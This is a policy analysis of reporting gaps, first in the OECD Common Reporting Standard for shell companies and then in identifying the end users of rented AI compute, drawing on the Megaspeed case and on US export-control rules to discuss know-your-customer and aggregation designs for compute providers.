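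An owner might try to move her company into the exempt category. The company would have to earn at least half its income from work for customers, or falsely certify that it did. That is harder than hiring a portfolio manager, which is all many private companies now need to do. The bank could ask for a list of customers or a licence.

Banks already look through managed investment entities resident outside the participating jurisdictions. If the OECD removed the residence condition, banks would apply the same procedure to the woman's company in the British Virgin Islands.

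The rest of the crypto framework is a less reliable model. *Ending the Crypto Tax Haven* (Noked 2025) calls it "deeply flawed" and describes other loopholes that owners could use to avoid reporting. The framework is also too new to show how well its look-through clause works in practice.

### The same company under each repair

The table shows who would have to report the woman for the Jersey account. In the last column, her company is resident in France instead of the British Virgin Islands.

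| Rule | Company in the British Virgin Islands | Company in France |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The company | Nobody |
| Narrower definition in tax havens only | The bank | Nobody |
| Narrower definition everywhere | The bank | The bank |
| Banks report every account | The bank | The bank |
| Present rules with stronger enforcement | The company, under greater threat of inspection | Nobody |
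| Crypto-asset clause added to the CRS | The bank and the company | The bank |

The crypto-asset clause looks like the best place to start. It would bring in an independent reporter for both companies without asking banks to trace the investors in large funds, and the OECD has already agreed to the principle. Its main drawback is the duplicate report, which the OECD could avoid by releasing companies with one or a few owners from their own reporting duty.

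None of the rule changes would expose a nominee who held the shares for the woman. She could also move the money into assets that the CRS does not cover, such as real estate. According to Parrinello, about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into UK property.

### Choosing a start date

If governments announce a change well in advance, banks have time to prepare, but owners also have time to close their accounts. Bomare and Collin found that some owners did so after earlier announcements. Noked and Marcone mention a retroactive start date as an alternative, which would leave less time for both withdrawals and preparation.

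They also suggest that banks could treat the affected accounts as pre-existing accounts. This would make the change easier for banks, but it could exempt accounts of up to $250,000. An owner with $1 million could keep $200,000 at each of five unrelated banks, and perhaps none of them would have to review her company. Governments could avoid this by not offering the exemption for these accounts.

### Why the CRS definition has not changed

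Noked sent the OECD an article about the gap in 2018 and raised it again in April 2022, when the OECD was consulting on the crypto framework and the CRS amendments. The framework and the amendments came out of the same review, in which the OECD closed the gap for crypto-assets but left it open for shares and bank deposits.

The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and Amendments to the Common Reporting Standard* (2022) says the amendments draw on the experience of governments and businesses in more than 100 jurisdictions. The amendments' aims include stronger due diligence and reporting. The OECD does not appear to have explained why it did not extend these aims to managed investment entities, and Noked and Marcone call the reason "unclear".

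The amendments even widen the category of managed investment entities. It can now include a company whose income comes from gains on crypto-assets, so the company's bank may no longer have to look for its owner. The OECD's amended commentary sets two limits on the category. A trust company does not manage a trust if it only provides a registered office or administration unrelated to the trust's investments. A company that buys shares in a mutual fund does not come under the fund's management just by investing in it. Neither limit affects the woman's company, because the Jersey bank chooses its investments.

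The OECD may have wanted to keep the CRS close to FATCA. Companies usually give banks the same classification under both systems, and a change to only one would make that harder. The crypto framework was new, so the OECD did not have to match an existing definition. But consistency with FATCA would not explain why the OECD left out the look-through clause, which works without changing a company's classification.

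On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed to recast the directive on administrative cooperation, which puts both the CRS and the crypto framework into EU law. Its *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) would combine the directive and its eight amendments in one text, remove overlapping requirements and make reports easier to match to taxpayers. It would include an automatic check of taxpayer numbers and let tax authorities use a European identifier for companies and trusts.

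These changes could help France use the reports it receives, but they would not produce the missing report on the woman. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) carry over the main reporting duties from the existing directives. The Commission's stated objectives do not include moving the duty to report from investment entities to banks, so there is no sign that the proposal is meant to close the gap. Every member state would have to agree to add such a change, because EU tax directives require unanimity.

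## Finding the end user when compute is resold

Customers can hide behind a company when they rent computing power, just as they can when they open a bank account. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a company in Shanghai can rent them in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore and use them over the internet. The data centre's operator may know only about the subsidiary.

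Governments want to know who the real user is mainly so they can enforce export controls. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its latest export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that anyone with access to enough computing power can train AI models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

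An international agreement to limit the training of very large AI models would create another reason to identify end users. To enforce a limit, governments would have to add up all the compute each developer used, and a developer with accounts under several names could stay below the limit on each account.

### The links between the chips and their user

Suppose the engineers in Shanghai train a model on 2,000 chips in Malaysia. Several parties may stand between them and the hardware, and each sees only part of the arrangement.

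| Party | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | How many chips it bought, where they are and who leases them | Who else has access |
| Data-centre operator, which supplies the building, power and cooling | Which company occupies the space and how much electricity it uses | What the machines compute, and for whom |
| Cloud provider, which rents out computing power through accounts | The account's name, payments and internet addresses, and how many chips are running | Whether the account holder is working for someone else |
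| Reseller | Its own customers and their payments | Whether a customer passes the access on |
| Customer | Who has the passwords | What the users do with the results |
| End user | What the chips are doing | |

One company can fill several of these roles. A large cloud provider often owns both the chips and the building, while a smaller one may rent space from a data-centre operator and sell all its capacity to a single customer.

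Even without a reseller, the provider has limited information about how its chips are used. In the usual arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the provider manages the hardware and the customer chooses the operating system and the software. The provider can see, for example, that 2,000 chips have been running for two months, which suggests that someone is training a large model, but it may not be able to tell whose model it is. It can also log who connects, when and from where, but if a reseller's customers all connect through the reseller's systems, the log may contain only the reseller's address.

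Banks look for a company's owners, but the user of a chip may own no part of the company that rents it. If the Singapore company is a subsidiary, an ownership check leads to the parent in Shanghai. If a Singaporean owns the company outright, and it rents the chips to do a job for a client in Shanghai, the check correctly identifies the Singaporean but misses the client. Lowering the ownership threshold below the banks' usual 25% would not help, because the client owns no share of the company.

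### What is known about Megaspeed

The largest recent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that obtained Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's biggest customer in the region. It reports that the businesswoman Alice Huang founded the company in 2023 and that Nvidia approved it within four days. But AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces the legal entity to 2015, when it was called 7Road International.

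Reuters journalists reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts the contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware at US$13.3 billion. Some of the largest were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex was getting access to the machines in overseas data centres rather than buying them.

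Apex also had a claim on some of the hardware. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found in corporate records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

Anyone who checked Apex's ownership would have found Alibaba, since Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease. The end user is much harder to identify. Alibaba both develops AI and sells cloud services, so its own engineers or its customers could have used the chips. The records that Reuters saw do not include the users' names.

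The public evidence supports some claims about Megaspeed much better than others:

| Claim | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apex contracted for large amounts of computing power from Megaspeed | Megaspeed's internal records | Documented |
| Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips remotely | Press reports | Reported, but the internal records name no end users |
| Alibaba's money paid for Megaspeed's chips | Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Nvidia's share price falls | Allegation |
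| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Criminal investigation in the United States, inquiries in Singapore and Malaysia | Unproven; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang | Bloomberg | Reported; the link to her does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed |

Until November 2026, US rules generally let a data centre abroad rent computing power to a Chinese company for remote use, but diversion, meaning shipping the same chips to China without a licence, was illegal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. Alibaba could therefore have rented everything in the records lawfully. But the November rule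 also makes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those claims significant but contestable.

### How long the authorities took

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) summarises the official account of what followed. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. US agents then inspected Megaspeed together with the Singapore authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

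On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse it. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the decision, notes that BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. Alibaba disputes the listing of its subsidiary Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. The US and Singapore investigations were still open on 24 November (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*).

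DayOne, a data-centre operator further along the chain, responded quickly to the listing. It had cut ties with Speedmatrix by 3 December, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne didn't need to find out who was using the chips, because BIS had named the company it was dealing with.

Better identification might not have led to a faster decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had acted late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a crisis with China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the blacklisting.

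### Intermediaries in the smuggling cases

US prosecutors have brought other cases in which an intermediary concealed who would get the chips. All of them concern hardware rather than remote access. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes three from 2025:

- In Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly used straw purchasers and US warehouses to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. One defendant, who pleaded guilty, had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.
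- Prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips for China with contracts that falsely named users in Malaysia and Thailand.
- Prosecutors charged two people with sending chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Their California company, ALX Solutions, was founded 20 days after the chips began to require a licence.

Apart from the guilty plea, these were accusations when Morrison Foerster described them in early 2026, but they suggest what an investigator can look for. In the ALX case, the money allegedly came from companies that the paperwork did not list as receiving any chips. A cloud provider could notice the same mismatch if one company opened an account and an unrelated company in another country paid for it. The independent Singapore firm with the client in Shanghai would pass an ownership check, but a payment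 mismatch would give the provider a reason to ask about it.

### How far the US rules reach

A duty to check can stop at the company that signs the contract, continue to its owners, or reach whoever uses the chips. The main US measures differ in how far they go.

| Measure | Status | How far the duty reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, January 2024 | Proposal | The customer and its owners, including customers of foreign resellers |
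| Guidance on chip diversion, May 2025 | Guidance | Users, but only as a warning sign |
| Export rule, January 2026 | In force | Remote users and their parent companies, for certain licensed chips |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Companies with direct or indirect access, and their parent companies, above a threshold |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House of Representatives | Would let BIS regulate foreign users |
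| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | No duty, only voluntary reports |

#### The 2024 proposal

The measure closest to bank rules is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). It would require US cloud providers to do four things:

1. Find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule does not apply.
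2. Collect a foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, the names of its beneficial owners, the places from which it will use the service, and the internet addresses it connects from.
3. Verify the identities of the customer and its owners before opening the account, and have a procedure for cases where this fails.
4. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or someone last uses it, and check periodically that they are still accurate.

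A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. Both tests apply, so a provider could not stop after finding one large shareholder, as a bank sometimes can under the CRS. The proposal does not define substantial control, and *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as one of the proposal's ambiguities.

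Resellers would have to run similar checks. A US reseller counts as a provider itself. A foreign reseller would need its own identification programme, and the US provider would have to make sure the programme existed and give the government a copy of it within ten days of a request. If a Singapore reseller bought capacity from a US provider and sold it to a company in Vietnam, the reseller would have to identify the Vietnamese company and its owners.

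The provider would depend on the reseller's honesty, much as the CRS depends on investment entities to report their own owners. Bombach and colleagues expect US providers to struggle to investigate and stop malicious cyber activity by foreign resellers. Oversight would be even harder if the Vietnamese company resold the capacity again. The proposed definition of a foreign reseller seems broad enough to cover that company, but the US provider would have no contract with it and might not know it was a reseller.

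The checks also would not cover a client that uses the Vietnamese company's account without having its own, because "customer" means whoever contracts for the service. The internet addresses might reveal the client, but the proposal would not require the provider to name it.

Under a separate duty, providers would have to report when a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, and identify the customer. They could do this only if they knew, or were told, what the customer was training.

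The proposal covers services owned by a US person or operated in the United States. It would probably not have covered Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out its own hardware in Southeast Asia, because Megaspeed was not reselling a US provider's service.

Each violation would carry a fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. But the rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide to the US rules for data centres, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), does not mention it.

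#### Warning signs and "knowledge"

In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags for companies that sell advanced chips. One is a cloud customer that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. Another is a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is based. BIS also recommends checking whether a data centre has the infrastructure to run the chips, with extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more.

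The guidance matters because many export rules depend on what a company knows. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know something or being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely ignore a red flag. In July 2025 a US supplier of chip-design software agreed to pay $140 million in a case that relied on this broader definition. Morgan Lewis describes the case as the first of its kind.

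Banks apply a similar "reason to know" standard to CRS self-certifications. Morgan Lewis warns data centres not to take "false comfort" in signed statements from customers, because a signature may not outweigh other evidence. These statements can also be difficult to get, since customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

Data centres do not have banks' long experience of checking customers, and Morgan Lewis notes that data centres are neither police nor financial institutions. Under the guidance, they are still expected to make difficult judgments about ownership and use.

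#### The January 2026 export rule

On 13 January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications to export some earlier-generation AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, exporters and buyers must meet conditions, including independent testing of the chips and checks on customers.

The company that receives the chips has to screen its own customers and end users to prevent unauthorised remote access. The rule restricts access to cloud services by "IaaS remote end users" who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. It also restricts access by users on US blacklists.

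This applies to the user of the chips as well as the direct customer. A Singapore subsidiary of a Russian company would fall under the restriction because of its parent, even if all its engineers worked in Singapore. But the conditions apply only to chips exported under these licences, not to the more advanced chips that Megaspeed was renting out.

#### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence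 Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The rule counts indirect access, so it still applies when a Chinese user goes through a reseller. It also covers changes after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian data centre has only Malaysian customers when it buys its chips but starts serving a large Chinese company two years later, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a licence at that point.

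The threshold for a significant amount is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000, so around 750 of them reach the threshold. The 440 systems in one of Apex's orders would far exceed it.

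Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies from these countries must identify their end users. Data centres that already provided such companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

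Of the measures in force, this one comes closest to a general look-through rule for compute. Some users would still be outside it or hard to find:

- The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. A person in China who privately owns a company headquartered in Singapore might not trigger it, although the data centre should discover the ownership.
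- The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources and operate as a unified whole. The rule does not appear to add up what the same user rents at unconnected sites.
- The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. It does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips from a data centre in the United States, which is where the 2024 proposal would have helped.
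- Knowledge is still necessary. A data centre that checks a reseller carefully and finds nothing suspicious may have no reason to know about a user behind it.

Identifying the user may also not be enough to tell whether the data centre needs a licence, because the requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops use to suggest products. Alibaba, for example, both runs online shops and trains AI models, so a data centre with Alibaba as its user would still need to know what the chips are being used for, which is harder to see from outside.

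The rule also works through licences instead of regular reports. A data centre that believes it has no users from the listed countries doesn't need a licence to serve them. BIS would have to inspect the data centre to learn whether it had checked for such users. Tax authorities have the same difficulty with an investment entity that files no CRS report.

BIS added a separate licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The licence requirement lets BIS ask questions before the chips leave, but an application can only describe the users the buyer expects or admits to. The public can comment on the whole rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

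#### The bills in Congress

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over foreign persons' remote access to controlled technology, including through cloud services, where their use of it poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the bill covers the person who gets access, it could reach the end user even when someone else signed the contract. It does not specify how a provider should find that person, so BIS would have to specify this through licences and their conditions.

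The Senate does not appear to have acted on it. In mid-November 2026 Tang reported only that it had passed the House, and described other senators' proposals, including one for the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Tracking would help find chips moved to China, but it would not identify who was using a chip located in Malaysia.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could help when a provider has noticed something suspicious but isn't sure a rule applies, though not when the provider would rather not look or risks losing a valuable customer.

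### Rules where the chips are

The Singapore and Malaysian inquiries into Megaspeed concern where the hardware went. Singapore investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia has been looking into whether companies re-exported chips they had imported. As the governments describe them, neither inquiry is about who used the chips over the internet, so a data centre that kept every server at its declared location but rented them all to an undisclosed user would fall outside both.

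The United States therefore has to find these users largely through companies and governments outside its territory. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the US export-control system. BIS has leverage because data centres want more American chips. It has less over a company that already has all the chips it needs, although it can still blacklist that company.

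## Designing a look-through rule for compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States make compute providers check their largest customers much as banks do. Once a customer's use passed a high threshold, the provider would have to

- identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check the details against government registries
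- ask what the compute is for, and watch whether the usage fits the answer
- report customers that match a high-risk profile, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from
- keep records, including records of customers it turned away.

Egan and Heim define a beneficial owner the same way the US proposal of 2024 later did, but they say much less about resellers. They write that the provider should, "where relevant", investigate the details of "sublessors", meaning customers who rent the compute on to others. They do not specify when this is relevant, or who must report if a sublessor has sublessors of its own.

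Later the same year, the two researchers sent BIS a comment, Heim and Egan (2023), *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. It builds on a 2023 executive order that called for foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers. It also recommends collecting the names of owners and key staff to counter shell companies.

Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points to banks' "enhanced due diligence" for riskier customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have governments or an international body impose the checks. Providers would link their usage logs to individual users' identities and refuse large amounts of compute to unverified users, and regulators would inspect the logs.

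*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring chips instead of customers. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Resellers matter less under this design because inspectors check what the chips are doing, regardless of who rented them. But Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. A single government could start checking customers without one.

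### Which customers to look through

A bank looks through passive companies but not active ones. That test would be backwards for compute, because a company with staff, offices and a real AI business is the kind of customer that might train a very large model. The exemption for companies listed on a stock exchange would not suit compute either, since a listed company such as Alibaba can be the user a government is looking for.

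Egan and Heim use the quantity of compute instead. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the maximum number of operations a customer could have run without needing to see the customer's data. The initial threshold could be the compute used to train models like GPT-4, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of models. The comment to BIS supports 10^26 operations, the figure in the executive order.

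Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less or far more than the threshold. They suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold before the provider has finished its checks, the provider should cut off access.

A customer can pass the threshold without having trained a model above it, because developers also use compute for experiments and for running finished models. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a system can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself. A provider can therefore use the threshold to choose which customers to investigate, but would need other evidence to show that one of them had broken a limit.

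Under the CRS, a company can stay below the $250,000 threshold by moving money out before 31 December. Similarly, if a compute rule counted use by calendar year, a 90-day training run that began in mid-November would be split about evenly between two years. A rolling total over, say, the past 12 months would avoid this, though the right period is a matter of judgment.

### Owner, payer or user

Tax usually follows ownership, so a bank needs to find the owner. A compute rule may need to find someone who owns nothing. Take the Singapore firm from the earlier example, which belongs to a Singaporean and rents chips to do a job for a client in Shanghai:

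| Whom the provider looks for | Whom it finds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | The Singaporean | The client has no stake in the firm |
| The payer | The client, if it pays the provider directly | The client can pay the firm, which then pays the provider |
| The user | The client | The provider may have only the firm's word for it |

The CRS rule on agents and nominees fits this case because it looks through them to the person they act for. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 seems to use a similar idea. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers compute that a data centre provides "to or for" companies from the listed countries. The Singapore firm is arguably renting the chips for its client, so the rule may cover this case.

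"User" also needs a definition. The Singapore firm's engineers may run the job while the client receives the finished model. A chatbot company may have millions of customers, none of whom decides what its chips do. The CRS rule for trusts is a better guide here than its rule for companies, because it covers everyone with a listed role, whether or not they are really in charge. A compute provider could report the company that signed the contract, its controlling persons, the payer, whoever directs the workload and whoever receives the resulting model, but not people who only send questions to the model. The provider's report should state each person's role, as the amended CRS requires.

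The difficulty is checking the answer. Egan and Heim concede that a provider may struggle to verify what customers tell it about their plans. Some cloud services even make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. The provider can still look for statements that don't fit:

- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes comparing a chip buyer's declared use with its line of business. A cloud provider could do the same with a customer.
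- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a big AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.
- Heim and Egan note that chips training a model exchange a lot of data within one cluster, while chips serving a finished model send small amounts to many outside addresses.

All three checks concern what the chips are for, and none reveals a hidden client's name. The provider depends on payment records, connection logs and the customer's honesty to learn that. User checks are therefore likely to be less reliable than a bank's ownership checks, which are also far from perfect.

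### Who reports when there is a reseller

A provider that sells 10,000 chips' worth of capacity to a reseller knows the reseller, and the reseller knows the customers, so it seems natural to let the reseller do the reporting. The 2024 US proposal does this by counting US resellers as providers (Nixon Peabody, *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service*, 2024) and requiring foreign resellers to identify their own customers.

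The CRS made the same choice for investment entities, and it worked poorly where the owner controlled the entity that was supposed to report her. A compute user could likewise set up a reseller to avoid being identified. The provider should therefore keep the duty to identify users unless the reseller meets conditions like these. This recommendation is an inference from the banking cases, and Egan and Heim do not propose it.

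1. **The reseller is independent of its customers.** No customer owns it, controls it, finances its hardware or supplies most of its revenue.
2. **A government supervises it.** Inspectors open its customer files, and it can lose its status or pay a fine.
3. **The provider can confirm its status** in a public register, using a number that belongs to that reseller alone.
4. **It files a report every period,** even if it has no large customers, so that a missing report stands out.

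Ownership alone would be too narrow a test of a reseller's independence from its customers. Apex, for example, was a very large customer of Megaspeed and had a claim on some of its hardware. A reseller in that position might hesitate to report its customer even if the customer owned no shares in it.

| Reseller | Who identifies the users |
|---|---|
| A supervised cloud company with thousands of unrelated customers | The reseller |
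| A supervised company that earns 80% of its revenue from one customer | The provider |
| A subsidiary of its own largest customer | The provider |
| An independent company that no government inspects | The provider |

If a reseller sells to another reseller, the same test would apply at each step. Suppose a provider sells to a large supervised reseller, which sells to a small firm with one customer. The small firm fails the test, so the large reseller has to find out who that customer is.

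Compute also allows a check that the CRS lacks. Under the CRS, the bank files nothing about an investment entity, so a tax authority has no total to compare with the entity's own report. A compute provider knows how many chip-hours it sold to a reseller, and the reseller's reports should account for all of them. If the provider sold 24 million chip-hours and the reseller reports 15 million for named large customers, 3 million for small ones and 1 million unused, an inspector can ask about the other 5 million. This comparison would reveal omitted customers but not false names.

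### Resellers in countries without the rule

Banks look through a managed investment entity if its country does not take part in the CRS. A provider could likewise identify the users behind any reseller in a country without a compute rule, and refuse to sell large amounts of compute to a reseller that would not name its users.

But the banking safeguard stops applying as soon as a country joins, even if that country inspects nobody. A compute rule could avoid this by relying on evidence of supervision, such as the result of a peer review, rather than on whether a country has joined. Egan and Heim suggest an intergovernmental body for compute modelled on the FATF. The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards and calls for extra checks on customers from those countries.

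The United States already treats some countries differently according to risk. For example, its November 2026 licence requirement applies to chips going to five countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal also included "special measures" for certain foreign jurisdictions.

None of this covers a provider that owns its chips, operates in a country without the rule and buys nothing from providers elsewhere. Governments that supply chips can make future deliveries conditional on customer checks, and Egan and Heim mention withholding chips as a last resort. Heim and Egan also warn that strict rules in one country could drive customers to less regulated ones, and that US providers might transfer ownership of their overseas data centres to foreign companies. Such a transfer would resemble an owner changing her company's classification so that her bank no longer has to report her.

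### Adding up use across providers

Suppose an international agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a developer called Elm wants to reach that figure without anyone noticing. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. This agrees with Heim and Egan's estimate of at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days. At their 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, it would cost about $350 million.

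Elm divides the work equally among three resellers. Each supplies about 10,700 chips and sees 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the limit. Whether anyone notices depends on how the rule adds up the use:

| Rule | If Elm signs all three contracts | If three Elm subsidiaries sign one each | If three unrelated contractors sign for Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reseller checks its own customer | 33%, three times | 33%, three times | 33%, three times |
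| An authority adds up use by customer identifier | 100% | 33%, three times | 33%, three times |
| An authority adds up use by controlling person or parent company | 100% | 100% | 33%, three times |
| An authority adds up use by end user | 100% | 100% | 100%, if the contractors name Elm |

With a shared identifier, all three resellers use the same number for the same company. Tax authorities struggle to match CRS reports on companies partly because they lack such a number. But a company identifier is not enough if Elm can create another company, so the report also needs to identify whoever controls the company.

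The ownership threshold matters again when the authority adds up compute use by controlling person. If five companies each own 20% of a joint venture, none reaches the 25% threshold. When the authority looks for runs to investigate, it might do better to count the joint venture's compute towards all five. That would overstate the total, as the CRS does when a bank attributes the whole balance to every controlling person. Each report should therefore identify the contract and the data centre, so that the authority can count each chip-hour once. The same details would prevent double counting if a provider and its reseller both report the same chips.

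#### When providers should start sharing

Heim and Egan foresaw that customers might split their work to stay below the threshold. The equivalent in banking is called "structuring". US banks have to report transactions above $10,000, so people broke up larger sums, and US law later made this a crime. Heim and Egan recommend that compute providers share information about customers who are approaching the threshold.

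In the example, however, Elm reaches only 33% of the limit at each reseller and sets off neither the 50% warning nor the 80% one, so sharing that began at 50% would start too late. If providers report customers above a fraction *r* of the limit, a customer that spreads its work over *k* providers can reach *k* × *r* of the limit without appearing in any report. To catch a split among ten providers, reporting has to start at 10% of the limit, which is about 3,200 chips for 90 days.

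Heim and Egan also want the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute goes to each region, including use below the threshold. A sudden rise could be a sign of structuring, but the figures would not identify Elm.

#### Who should do the adding

Antitrust law may prevent competing providers from exchanging customer lists freely. Heim and Egan suggest that providers could instead send the information only to the government, or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. With three Elm subsidiaries, this method would find no match unless the lists also included the parent company.

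If the resellers are in different countries, the authorities also have to exchange reports. The CRS is a poor model for this exchange. It sends information to the owner's home country, which wants to collect the tax. But a developer's home government might support a secret training run, so sending the reports only there could defeat the purpose. An agreement between rivals would probably need an international body, or a rule that every party receives the totals.

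### Whether one run can be split across sites

The example matters only if Elm can combine three separate sites in one training run. In 2023, Heim and Egan could still argue that leading developers needed large, tightly connected clusters, which providers would notice. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could spread a run over separate sites, though less efficiently, and cites earlier research in which linking large data centres was judged feasible.

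Customer checks would then matter more, because the size of one cluster would reveal less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that providers will struggle to detect a split run unless they share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more pessimistic critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that controlling it would unrealistically require controlling all distributed computing.

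That seems too pessimistic for a run like Elm's. Each third of it needs more than 10,000 chips, and very few customers place orders of that size. A low threshold for each site would also help. The November 2026 US rule applies at around 750 H100s, so it would easily cover each of the three sites if Elm had its headquarters in China. To stay below that level, Elm would have to split the run across more than 40 sites, and the rule might still count them together, because data centres can be linked digitally.

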